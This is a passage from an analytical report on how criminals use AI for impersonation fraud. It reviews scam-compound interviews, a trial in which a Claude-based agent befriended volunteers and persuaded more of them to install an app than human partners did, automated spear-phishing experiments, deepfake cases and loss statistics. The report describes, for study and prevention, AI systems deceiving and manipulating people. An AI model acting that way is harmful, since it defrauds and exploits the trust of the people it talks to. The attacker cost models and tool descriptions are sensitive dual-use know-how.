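From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Workers pasted in text and copied out the result to polish drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, and write replies based on the conversation so far. These 34 people were not a random sample of the industry, but since all of them reported using ChatGPT, the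 practice was probably not rare.

Automation was much less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 people described AI-written greetings, shared collections of successful prompts, or trials in which one worker used AI to keep several conversations going at once. Running several conversations at once is the most direct way to increase each worker's output. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage or the whole fraud.

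Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for each message through an API, which lets software use a model directly. Gressel and colleagues give no prices. The chats run by Squire's fake furniture sellers cost only about 1.5 cents each, but they were short. A romance fraud lasts for weeks, and the software has to process a summary of the earlier conversation again with each reply. Copying and pasting through an ordinary ChatGPT account avoids the charge per message but takes a worker's time. Gressel and colleagues expect falling AI prices and police raids on compounds to push gangs towards full automation.

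All 145 insiders said that gangs reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake then can waste weeks of work. These specialists must also manage the fake investment platform and the movement of money.

Having a person carry out the final stage of a scam also helps to hide the fraud from AI companies. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 conversations for each of several kinds of scam and ran them through three content filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance scams, in which the AI's part was friendly chat. The researchers considered even those few flags mistaken because the flagged text was harmless. A gang posing as tax officers would gain less from leaving the final stage to a person, because its threats start almost at once.

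### Software that helps the worker

At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, TD Bank investigator Eric Huber showed similar tools from inside Southeast Asian compounds, according to Witts (2026) in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*. They included translation software, reply generators and a customer-management system for victims. One app, Editone, takes a victim's profile and an invented persona, suggests more convincing replies and has voice cloning built in. The customer-management system records how far each fraud has got and sets daily contact targets, and workers who miss the targets face punishment.

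Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the attack. Such software should let each worker handle more victims, but Witts gives no figure for the increase. Translation may matter more for reach than for speed, since a worker who speaks one or two languages can now write to people in many countries. Huber's evidence comes from tools that specialised criminal groups sell, so it is better evidence of what gangs can buy than of how many use these tools.

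In July 2026 a UN threat assessment described the effect on labour more strongly, stating that generative AI had "dramatically reduced the technical barriers and workforce requirements" of sophisticated fraud (quoted in Biometric Update's *Deepfakes become part of organized crime’s industrial technology stack*). Yet in September UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, cited an estimate of at least 300,000 people working in the scam industry, many of them trafficked. Both can be true if gangs use the time they save to approach more people instead of employing fewer workers. Testing that would require data on how many victims each worker handled before and after the tools arrived, which neither source provides.

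### An AI agent against human operators

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could take over the trust-building stage completely. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through a university. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day for seven days messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. The volunteers thought that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human.

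One partner was a person from the university who had six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and imitated the delays and small mistakes of ordinary texting. Both partners followed the same broad plan, based on real scam playbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

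Volunteers trusted the AI more, and the difference in overall trust scores was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and on how connected people felt. Its leads on reliability and on a scale of online trust were small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 22 volunteers, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human partners, or about ten people against four. Depending on how many volunteers installed both apps, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 3% and 18% of the time.

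The two requests also differed, as the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app that it had begun mentioning on the fifth day. ViKing's calls and the survey of 4,100 Americans both showed how much the story and setting can matter, so the difference in apps may explain part of the gap.

Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners had neither months of experience in manipulation nor the desperation of forced workers, which probably made them a weaker baseline than a real gang. But they were probably a stronger baseline in another respect, because workers in compounds manage dozens of conversations at once. The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from the attention it gave volunteers, who sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. One called the conversations "almost addictive". A worker with 30 victims couldn't give each of them that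 much time, but software could.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which can make people exaggerate their earlier doubts. But volunteers who had noticed no difference would have been right only about half the time. As with ViKing, many people seem to have noticed something odd and carried on anyway.

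The rule of 15 minutes a day removed the point at which most targets would have stopped replying, so the trial is weak evidence on whether AI is better at finding victims. The trial, which had 22 volunteers, compared work done without AI to work done entirely by AI. It had no group in which a person sent replies drafted by AI, which is how the compounds mostly worked.

### Human, automated and combined email

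The only clean comparison that includes people and AI working together comes from spear phishing, or fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient. Fred Heiding, who also led the survey of 4,100 Americans, ran the study with a different team. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in February 2026, describes how 101 people from universities and the surrounding areas each received one of four kinds of email. They had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know that the researchers would record whether they clicked on a link.

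| Email | Human work on the message | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | Light editing of an existing text | 12% |
| Human experts | A message written to suit many fields of research | 54% |
| Fully automated | None | 54% |
| AI with human checks | 2 minutes 41 seconds on average | 56% |

For the automated emails, software searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. In the combined group, two of the researchers could correct the information or edit the text before the software sent it.

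The extra human work produced no measurable gain. Recipients clicked on 14 of 26 automated emails (54%) and 14 of 25 combined ones (56%), so the two-point difference comes from the size of the groups. The 25 combined emails took 2 minutes 41 seconds each, or more than an hour in total. Full automation ranks first in the paper's own profit model, which uses a longer time of 4 minutes 24 seconds for each combined email.

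The groups were too small to show that checking is useless, since its effect could be anywhere from about 25 points fewer clicks to 29 points more. How the researchers spent their time is better evidence. They corrected the information about the target in only 8% of cases and edited the text in 48%, and three-quarters of those edits changed little more than a word or two. Even when nothing needed changing, a check took about a minute.

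Whether a check is worth that minute depends on how much the fraud could earn. Suppose the email starts a CEO fraud worth £10,000 and the checker's time costs £10 an hour, as in the earlier example. A check then costs about 45 pence and would pay for itself with one extra success in about 22,000 attempts. A gang with a few rich targets would be foolish to skip it, if only to make sure that the software had researched the right person, but one sending thousands of emails for small sums has much less reason to bother.

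Human checking also seems to have quickly become less useful. In a set of AI-written emails from 2023, three-quarters needed changes to make them credible or relevant. None of the 2024 emails did, though some had small faults of language or structure. The models in the experiment are now old, so emails from current ones probably need even less correction.

The comparison with human experts is weaker than the matching 54% suggests. The experts' email was only partly tailored, while the AI's used details of each person's projects and interests. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per target researching and writing fully tailored emails by hand for four targets, but they didn't send participants such emails. The experiment therefore didn't test whether fully tailored emails written by people would have done better than the AI's.

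A formatting mistake also makes the expert result harder to interpret. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of their recipients, presumably eight people, clicked. That leaves five clicks from the other 13 recipients, or 38%. With so few people the difference could be luck, but the experts' click rate might have been lower without the mistake.

A click also comes very early in a fraud. The experiment covers research and first contact, which the compounds give to their most junior staff, and stops before anyone has to answer a suspicious question or ask for money. It supports the view that people aren't needed to write a first email, but it has no bearing on the calls that gangs reserve for their best talkers.

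### Live voices in real attacks

Delay is no longer much of an obstacle to live voice conversion. Zhang and colleagues cite a delay of a tenth of a second or less for the software. The phone line adds to that, but ViKing's callers took far longer to reply and most people still stayed on the line.

There is much less evidence that fraudsters often use live conversion. Group-IB wrote that real-time deepfake vishing "in the wild remains limited", but expected it to become more common soon, in an article republished in SecureLogix's *The Anatomy of a Deepfake Vishing Attack* (August 2025). Elsewhere, Group-IB describes live deepfakes as "on the rise", under a heading that covers impersonation fraud in general. Both statements could be true if live use was growing from a low level, though Group-IB sells fraud protection and so has some interest in reporting growth.

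Fraudsters may have had little reason to use live voice conversion. A recorded clip is easier to use, and a caller who poses as a bank clerk doesn't need to sound like a particular person. Cases may also be hard to count, because a victim who hears a familiar voice on the phone usually can't tell afterwards whether it was a recording, a converted voice or a good mimic.

Researchers at the security company NCC Group cloned voices in real time during attacks on real organisations, as part of security assessments. They obtained confidential information and persuaded people in important operational jobs to act for them, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*. But skilled callers can also get information from employees in their own voices, as the human teams at DEF CON did. To measure what the clone added, testers would have to make the same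 calls with and without it.

### Face swapping in the compounds

There is more evidence of live face swapping. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues described the use of synthetic media, such as short video calls with a swapped face to "prove" the persona was real. These calls were rare, and some gangs used a human stand-in.

Scam compounds also appear to employ specialists for video calls. *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025), a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, reports that people known as "AI models" take these calls using Haotian AI, the face-swapping software that Pasternak and colleagues had in mind when they designed their test. It claims that most romance-baiting call centres use the software, but gives no source. If calls are short and rare, one performer could serve many workers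 who only type, and play a different persona on each call. The gang would save on recruiting performers who look like the people in the stolen photographs.

404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* offers the best public evidence of what the Haotian AI software can do. The reporter obtained a copy in 2026, which ran on a gaming laptop. On a Microsoft Teams call, he watched his own face move on another person's body, including his stubble and the bags under his eyes. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, the investigation found that Haotian AI had earned its makers more than $4 million and was probably built on free, open-source tools. Buyers were therefore paying mainly for technical support, much as ATHR's buyers pay for a finished kit.

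By 2024, some sellers of deepfake tools offered same-day installation at the customer's premises in several Southeast Asian countries, according to PCrisk's *Cybercrime Cartels In South East Asia Leveraging AI*, which summarises a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report. Sellers were also adding voice swapping to their face-swapping products. UNODC (2024) found that mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups rose by more than 600% in the first half of that year on the online platforms it monitored. That figure measures advertising and talk, which can grow much faster than use.

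Most face-swapping tools are less capable than Haotian AI appears to be. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 tools discussed on criminal forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into another program as if it came from a camera. None could clone a voice, so an attacker who wanted both would need a second product or a seller who bundled them. The review relied on the makers' own descriptions and did not test the tools, so it may overstate what they can do.

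Recordings of real calls confirm that fraudsters use live face swaps. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a Skype call in which a man with a greying beard, whose face is apparently fake, compliments an elderly woman, who laughs. The Independent reports a similar clip that the fraud researcher David Maimon found in a fraudsters' group. Members post such videos to brag, so the clips leave out calls on which the face swap failed or the target hung up.

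Face swaps can also help after the victim has paid. A gang needs accounts to receive and move the money, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for an identity document and a live video of their face. Seals (2026) reports in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* that Huber demonstrated ProKYC, a kit that forges both. If it works reliably, a gang needs fewer people to open accounts under false names. Older versions now succeed less often, and newer ones have added features to get past the improved checks. The World Economic Forum reviewed eight tools for feeding fake video into identity checks and concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern systems reliably.

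## Incident records, loss figures and surveys

If AI makes impersonation cheaper, criminals should eventually commit more frauds, take more from each victim, or both. Figures from police forces, complaint centres and pollsters might show such a change, but they measure victims' losses rather than attackers' costs, and most of them depend on victims noticing that a fraudster used AI.

### The Arup fraud

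Fortune (2024) reported that at the start of 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The money went to five local bank accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

An Arup employee received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He had doubts but put them aside. He joined a video conference with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. The fraudsters had built the fakes from public YouTube clips and recorded the videos in advance, according to police officer Baron Chan, quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Nobody in the meeting held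 a conversation with the employee. The fake finance chief gave his instructions and hurriedly ended the meeting, and further payment orders came by instant message, China Daily (2024) reported.

According to police, AI only had to produce recorded clips in this case, which is easier than running a live deepfake, although the case could easily be mistaken for one. Recordings suit a meeting in which a boss gives orders, since staff are unlikely to interrupt. The gang behind the fake Le Drian also kept its video call short.

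People still had to pick the target, write the first message, keep up the deception over WhatsApp and email, send the payment orders and arrange five accounts to receive the money. The Standard also mentions "one-to-one" video conferences with Hong Kong staff. If anyone spoke live on those calls, the fraud used more advanced technology than the police description of the main meeting suggests. According to Dezeen, Arup said its internal systems were not compromised, so the fraudsters apparently got the money by persuasion alone.

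One case isn't enough to tell how much of the $25.6 million loss was due to the fake video. The employee was suspicious of the first message, so the video meeting probably mattered. But the Le Drian impersonation, which used a silicone mask, brought in more money in total, so a loss of this size doesn't require AI.

Such cases also seem to be rare in police records. Hong Kong's police received three reports of deepfake fraud in 2024, against 9,204 of telephone deception, which cost victims HK$2.91 billion, according to the Hong Kong government. In one of the three deepfake cases, a second company lost HK$4 million in May after a similar fake meeting. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* records that in June 2024 a lawmaker cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in one year. The study and the police figures could both be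 right if the study counted failed attempts, such as fake faces that an identity check rejected. The only case that the police found in 2023 was of that general type. A gang had used face swapping to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*.

Fraud of all kinds grew slowly in Hong Kong after the Arup case. There were 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier, according to a lawmaker's question in the government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud*.

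### Frauds from 2025 and 2026

Some of the largest recent impersonation frauds look much like the calls from fake IRS officers a decade ago. In December 2025 Indian investigators, working with the FBI, raided an illegal call centre in Noida, near Delhi. Its callers had posed as technical support staff and as officials of American agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration. They deceived more than 600 Americans, who reported losses of $48.7 million. A month earlier, police in San Diego had moved against a network accused of taking more than $40 million from over 500 people. Losses in both cases averaged about $80,000 per victim. The FBI doesn't mention AI in its summary of either case, but the gangs may still have used it.

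In a 2026 warning, the FBI described fraudsters who pose as its staff and pretend to help people who have already lost money to a scam with their complaints. The fraudsters promote the scheme with AI-generated videos and collect victims' personal details through fake websites.

In this scheme, as in the Arup and N3ON frauds, AI produced recorded material for a scam that otherwise followed an old pattern. That may partly reflect which cases come to light, since a live phone call usually leaves no recording to examine afterwards.

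### The FBI's count of AI-related complaints

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes the totals every year. In April 2026 it reported losses from AI-related scams for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

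A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. The label therefore leaves out victims who didn't notice or didn't mention AI, and can include people who were wrong about it. It could also cover frauds in which AI was only the selling point. Someone who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading robot" would mention AI even if people wrote the whole sales pitch. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million, so such cases could account for much of the total.

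The frauds that involve impersonation most directly have a much smaller AI share:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | AI-related share of 2025 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $0.92 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | 2.0% |
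| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | 0.9% |
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |

Business email compromise covers frauds like the one against Arup, in which someone tricks a company into sending a payment, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. Confidence fraud includes fake calls from a relative in distress, probably the best-known use of voice cloning. The FBI puts losses to distress scams at just over $5 million. The AI shares in the table may be somewhat too low, because the FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints.

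Losses from the impersonation frauds in the first four rows rose by 30% in 2025, to $6.9 billion. Complaints that refer to AI account for $76 million of that. Even if all the frauds in those complaints were new in 2025, they would explain less than 5% of the increase.

Losses to government impersonation almost doubled in a year, mostly because complaints rose by 87%. The average loss barely changed, from about $23,400 to $24,600. Either there were more of these frauds or more people reported them. Cheaper automated callers could have increased the number of frauds, but so could more call centres, a new cover story or better lists of targets. Targeting may have changed, because losses among people over 60 rose by about 60%, according to AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, compared with 26% for everyone.

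Cloning an executive's voice or face should help criminals most in business email compromise, yet the average loss from that fraud fell from about $137,000 in 2023 to $123,000 in 2025. The number of complaints rose by only 15% in those two years, a modest increase if a wave of cheap, small attacks was pulling the average down.

Total losses aren't growing faster either. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before voice cloning was cheap and widely known, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the three years since. Other things also changed over that period, including the use of cryptocurrency, so the slower growth doesn't prove that AI had no effect. But the faster growth before 2023 makes the rise to $20.9 billion weak evidence of AI's impact.

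### Asking victims

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (June 2026) is based on a survey of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, so it does not rely on victims filing complaints. Of these adults, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup asked them, "Did the scam include any of the following?", and 12% said yes to AI or a deepfake, one of the features listed.

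Gallup's 12% is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, probably in large part because the two figures were collected differently. Gallup asked people about AI directly, while the FBI counts only those who mentioned it themselves. Gallup also asked about only the most costly scam in each household, and some respondents were answering for a relative. The phrase "AI or a deepfake" could cover anything from a cloned voice to an advertisement with a computer-generated picture, so the 12% doesn't measure the share of scams that used a fake voice or face. Gallup notes that respondents judged for themselves whether AI was involved, and that this may be hard to detect.

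Victims are unreliable judges of whether a fraudster used AI, and they err in both directions. All the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT at work, but only 2.7% of the FBI's confidence and romance complaints refer to AI. A victim has no way of knowing that a chatbot polished the messages. People also often mistake real voices for fake ones. In Müller and Choong's online game, players called 71% of the fake clips fake, but also 36% of the real ones. If victims judged callers that way, 36% would report a synthetic voice even if no fraudster used one. If a fifth of fraudsters did, the figure would rise only to 43%. Real victims evidently suspect AI less readily than the players did, but a figure made up partly of false alarms will always change less than the actual use of AI.

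Most frauds also never reach the police. Gallup found that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement. A later survey by other pollsters, described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found 15%. Scaling up official figures to allow for unreported scams therefore gives totals that differ by about a factor of two, depending on the survey used.

People are also more likely to report larger losses. The Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement received reports of 20% of scams that cost victims $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost under $125. The small frauds that cheap automation should help most are therefore the least likely to be reported. If AI agents were now taking $50 each from many thousands of people, few of those thefts would appear in complaint records.

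To correct for unreported losses, the Consumer Federation of America tried to estimate the full total. It put Americans' losses to online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied all of the FBI's figures by the same number. If so, the $6.3 billion figure adds no information about AI to what the FBI had already published.

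### Asking companies

Surveys of companies suggest much bigger losses. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey by Pindrop, which sells software for detecting synthetic voices. Of the more than 250 American security leaders surveyed, 74% said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake attack in the past 12 months. A quarter of that group reported losses of more than $1 million.

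Those answers are hard to square with the FBI's figures. A quarter of 74% of 250 companies is about 46, and at $1 million or more each, they lost at least $46 million. In 2025, the FBI received 135 complaints of business email compromise in the United States that mentioned AI, with total losses of $30 million. The two figures cover different periods, and companies may prefer to keep such losses quiet. Pindrop's figure also includes cleanup costs and staff time, which the FBI doesn't count. Even so, it would be remarkable if a few dozen companies in one survey had lost more than all the businesses in those FBI complaints combined.

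The respondents may also not be typical. Companies that have had a deepfake scare are probably more willing to answer a survey about deepfakes, and security managers have an interest in showing that the threat deserves a budget. They reported suspected attacks, so a caller who merely sounded odd could count. Pindrop also gets more business when companies are worried. The survey could still be accurate, but it would take invoices or insurance claims to show that the typical loss is anywhere near $1 million.

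### When a few answers make the total

In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why loss surveys go wrong. A few people bear most cybercrime losses, so a sample that represents the population well can still represent the losses badly. Researchers estimate a national total by multiplying every answer by the same large number. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Errors don't cancel out either, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero.

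Gallup's estimate that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025 is sensitive to a few large losses, as Gallup acknowledges. Gallup multiplied the number of adults (267 million) by the share who said they had personally been scammed (5.8%) and by their average loss ($4,371). Only about 300 people in the sample said they had been scammed. Each respondent represents roughly 52,000 adults, so a single $100,000 loss would add about $5 billion to the total. Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

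The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. Gallup calculated the interval by resampling its survey answers, and a sample of 300 victims will usually miss losses that happen to only one victim in 1,000. Across all the scams in the survey, including those against other household members, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Malek Ash (2026) reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that 56% of the scams cost $500 or less.

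A single case can skew official totals just as much when the category is small. If the Arup fraud had happened in the United States in 2025 and been reported to the FBI, it would have nearly doubled the year's AI-related losses from business email compromise. A newspaper could then have reported a surge in deepfake fraud based on one incident.

### What trend data can detect

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. This is also true of the evidence on voice and video impersonation. More data of the same kind would help only up to a point, mainly because the people who supply the figures don't know whether AI was involved.

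Repeating the Gallup survey with a sample of the same size could reliably detect only large changes. The share of scams that people think involved AI would have to rise from 12% to about 17%, and the $68 billion total would have to nearly double, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, the higher share might only mean that people had heard more about deepfakes.

The FBI's complaint counts cover far more cases, so chance matters much less, and a doubling such as the one in government impersonation is probably real. But the counts can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. Comparing types of fraud would give a better clue. AI would be a more likely cause than a general rise in crime if losses grew fastest in frauds where it replaces the most labour and hardly at all where it replaces little. The figures so far show no clear pattern of this kind. Government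 impersonation, which automated callers could take over, grew very fast, but technical support fraud was already growing quickly in 2024, when AI callers were new and expensive.

If attackers' costs fell but they kept making the same number of attempts with the same success, none of these figures would show the change. A gang that replaced half its callers with software would make more profit, but its victims would lose the same amount as before. The number of frauds might also stay level because something else limits it, such as the supply of bank accounts for cashing out.

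The clearest sign of cheap automation would be many more victims who each lose less. A repeated household survey could show this as a falling median loss and a rising share of adults who say they lost money, and it would include the small frauds that hardly anyone reports. Gallup's current question about attempted scams would be less useful because its highest answer is "once a day or more", which 41% of adults already choose. Someone whose fraudulent calls rose from one a day to ten would give the same answer as before.

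## Economic models of the attacker

Complaint records and surveys measure what victims lost, but whether AI makes a fraud worth attempting also depends on what the attacker spends. A simple model can weigh those costs against the success rates and prices from the experiments. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the model is better at showing which inputs matter than at predicting an attacker's income.

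### The profit of one attempt

On average, a single attempt earns the attacker

profit = c × k × V − L − R − F/N

where:

- c is the compliance rate
- k is the chance of cashing out once the target has complied
- V is the sum taken from the target
- L is the cost of labour for the attempt
- R is the running cost, such as speech software and the phone line
- F is the fixed cost, spread over N attempts

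Setting the profit to zero and solving for V gives the break-even victim value, the smallest sum obtainable from a target at which an attempt pays for itself:

V* = (L + R + F/N) / (c × k)

ViKing, the automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues tested, cost about 39 cents a call whether or not the volunteer gave anything away. If people comply as often as the best-warned group did and every cash-out works, an attacker breaks even when each successful cash-out yields $1.16, the same as the published cost per success. If the cash-out works only half the time, the break-even value doubles to $2.32. If it also turns out that only one call in 100 gets the person to comply, the break-even value rises to $78.

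These figures leave out labour and fixed cost. Suppose the caller cost $16,120 to build, the estimate Heiding and colleagues use in their study of AI voices. To recover this, a campaign of 1,000 calls would have to make $16.12 per call, and one of a million calls less than two cents.

An attacker's expected revenue is the compliance rate times the chance of cashing out times the sum taken, so halving any of these halves revenue. Costs are subtracted from revenue, so cutting them raises profit proportionally little for an attacker who spends a small part of revenue, but a great deal for one who spends nearly all of it.

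### The claim of fiftyfold profits from email

Heiding and others had already made a similar calculation for email in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). They assumed that an ordinary phishing email takes 15 minutes to find or write, valued that time at what the attacker could have earned elsewhere, and worked out how much revenue would make the attack worthwhile. Attacks using emails written by a language model needed very little revenue.

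*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the experiment with 101 email recipients, makes the larger claim. It estimates that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, provided the attacker recovers the cost of developing the software. A person took about 34 minutes to research a target and write a tailored email, while the software did both for about four cents.

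A ratio of profits can be misleading because it becomes very large when the baseline profit is close to zero. At $10 an hour, 34 minutes of work cost $5.67. If an email brought in $5.78 on average, the human attacker would make 11 cents and the automated one $5.74, about 50 times as much. If it brought in $50, automation would add only 13% to the profit. If it brought in $5, the human attacker would lose money and the ratio would be meaningless. "Up to 50 times" therefore describes a best case for AI, and the extra profit in dollars would be a more useful figure.

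The email model also converts clicks into money using a conversion rate, the share of opened links that end in a successful fraud. Full automation comes out ahead whether that rate is low, medium or high. But the rate doesn't include the hours someone may spend on each conversion. In a CEO fraud, the target may call back with questions, and answering them can take longer than writing the email did.

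### The voice estimates

AI does much worse in the voice study. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, and that three of the six AI systems (Llama, OpenAI's and Play.AI) would also lose money. The other three (Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs) would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the AI caller would take 260 hours at $62 an hour, roughly what a machine-learning engineer earns, for a total of $16,120.

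Heiding and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to call continuously for 226 to 655 days to earn that back. Those periods assume a single phone line that runs day and night. For ElevenLabs, $16,120 spread over 226 days of 24 hours is $2.97 an hour, which matches the top of the estimated range. But software, unlike a trained caller, can be copied, and a hundred lines would pay back the same fixed cost a hundred times as fast:

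| Voice | Profit per line per hour | Payback with one line | Payback with 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 days | 2.3 days |
| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 days | 2.8 days |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 days | 6.6 days |

The fixed cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the published payback periods suggest. If the estimate is right, a hundred ElevenLabs lines would make $2.6 million a year from a system that one engineer could build in under seven weeks. Returns that high should attract many attackers. Either the estimate is too high, many attackers have yet to start, or something other than the cost of holding the conversations is stopping them.

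Part of the explanation is probably that an attacker can't keep a hundred lines busy for long. If calls lasted 109 seconds, as ViKing's fraudulent ones did, a hundred lines running all day would make about 79,000 calls. The attacker would need that many new people willing to talk each day, including overnight, and phone numbers that telephone companies hadn't blocked.

### What happens when the assumptions change

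The comparison with human callers depends heavily on wages. In an online comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines on $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected that to change in the coming years. If the comment rests on the same estimates, such a worker must bring in at least $5 an hour to match the best AI voice. The American caller, who loses $27 an hour, must then cost at least $32 an hour. On the federal minimum wage of $7.25, the same caller would lose a little over $2 an hour at most, so the large loss comes mostly from assuming a well-paid fraudster.

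The call centres that posed as the IRS did far better than any caller in the model. They took in about $20 per worker per hour and reportedly paid the worker about 60 cents. An equally persuasive AI would cost $4.80 an hour at ElevenLabs' rate, leaving the gang about $15 rather than $19. Those gangs had bought lists, trained staff and a frightening story, so their takings don't show what a beginner would make. But the figures suggest that the model's estimate of takings is too low for a well-run fraud, and that a gang with very cheap labour has little reason to replace it.

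Heiding wrote in another comment that for email, by contrast, AI is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. The figures support this, since 34 minutes of work at $2 an hour costs $1.13, or 28 times the software's four cents. To match the same worker's wage, the price of live speech would have to fall from roughly 5 cents a minute for OpenAI's current service to about 3.3 cents, a further cut of about a third.

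Suppose an ElevenLabs line costs $4.80 an hour to run. To make a profit of $2.97 an hour, it has to take in $7.77. The table changes the other assumptions one at a time to show how they matter.

| Change | Profit per line per hour | Payback with one line | Payback with 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.97 | 226 days | 2.3 days |
| Building takes 10 hours, not 260 | $2.97 | 9 days | 2 hours |
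| Running cost falls by a third | $4.57 | 147 days | 1.5 days |
| A fifth of the money is never cashed out | $1.42 | 474 days | 4.7 days |
| Half of those counted as complying don't pay | −$0.92 | Never | Never |

The build cost has probably already fallen a lot. A phone system that once needed several separate components "can now be created in minutes", according to the Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, because newer models listen and speak by themselves and public code connects them to a phone line. The build time for a simple caller is probably closer to ten hours than 260, though a fraudster would still need time to test it and write a convincing story.

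The last row is the most worrying for the estimate because the survey counted people who were unsure as complying. On these assumptions, the ElevenLabs line stops making money once 38% of the expected payments fail to arrive. For Sesame, with the same running cost, the limit is 18%. If each line is losing money, adding more increases the loss, so a hundred lines that each lose 92 cents an hour lose $92 an hour.

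The survey doesn't measure the chance of cashing out either. Takings depend on this chance multiplied by the compliance rate, so the same limits apply to the product of the two. If a fifth of the supposed payers changed their minds and banks stopped a quarter of the remaining payments, takings would fall by 40%, and none of the six voices would make a profit at that running cost. The finding that AI calls are "economically viable for several models" is therefore fragile. It could also be too pessimistic, since a better story or list of targets would raise takings just as easily.

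### Cheap attempts and middling targets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler model for hacking, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Attackers have therefore had to choose between depth (a lot of effort on one rich target) and breadth (the same attack on millions of people). Ordinary people have been fairly safe from tailored attacks because tailoring took too many hours to be worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues argue that with language models, attackers no longer have to choose.

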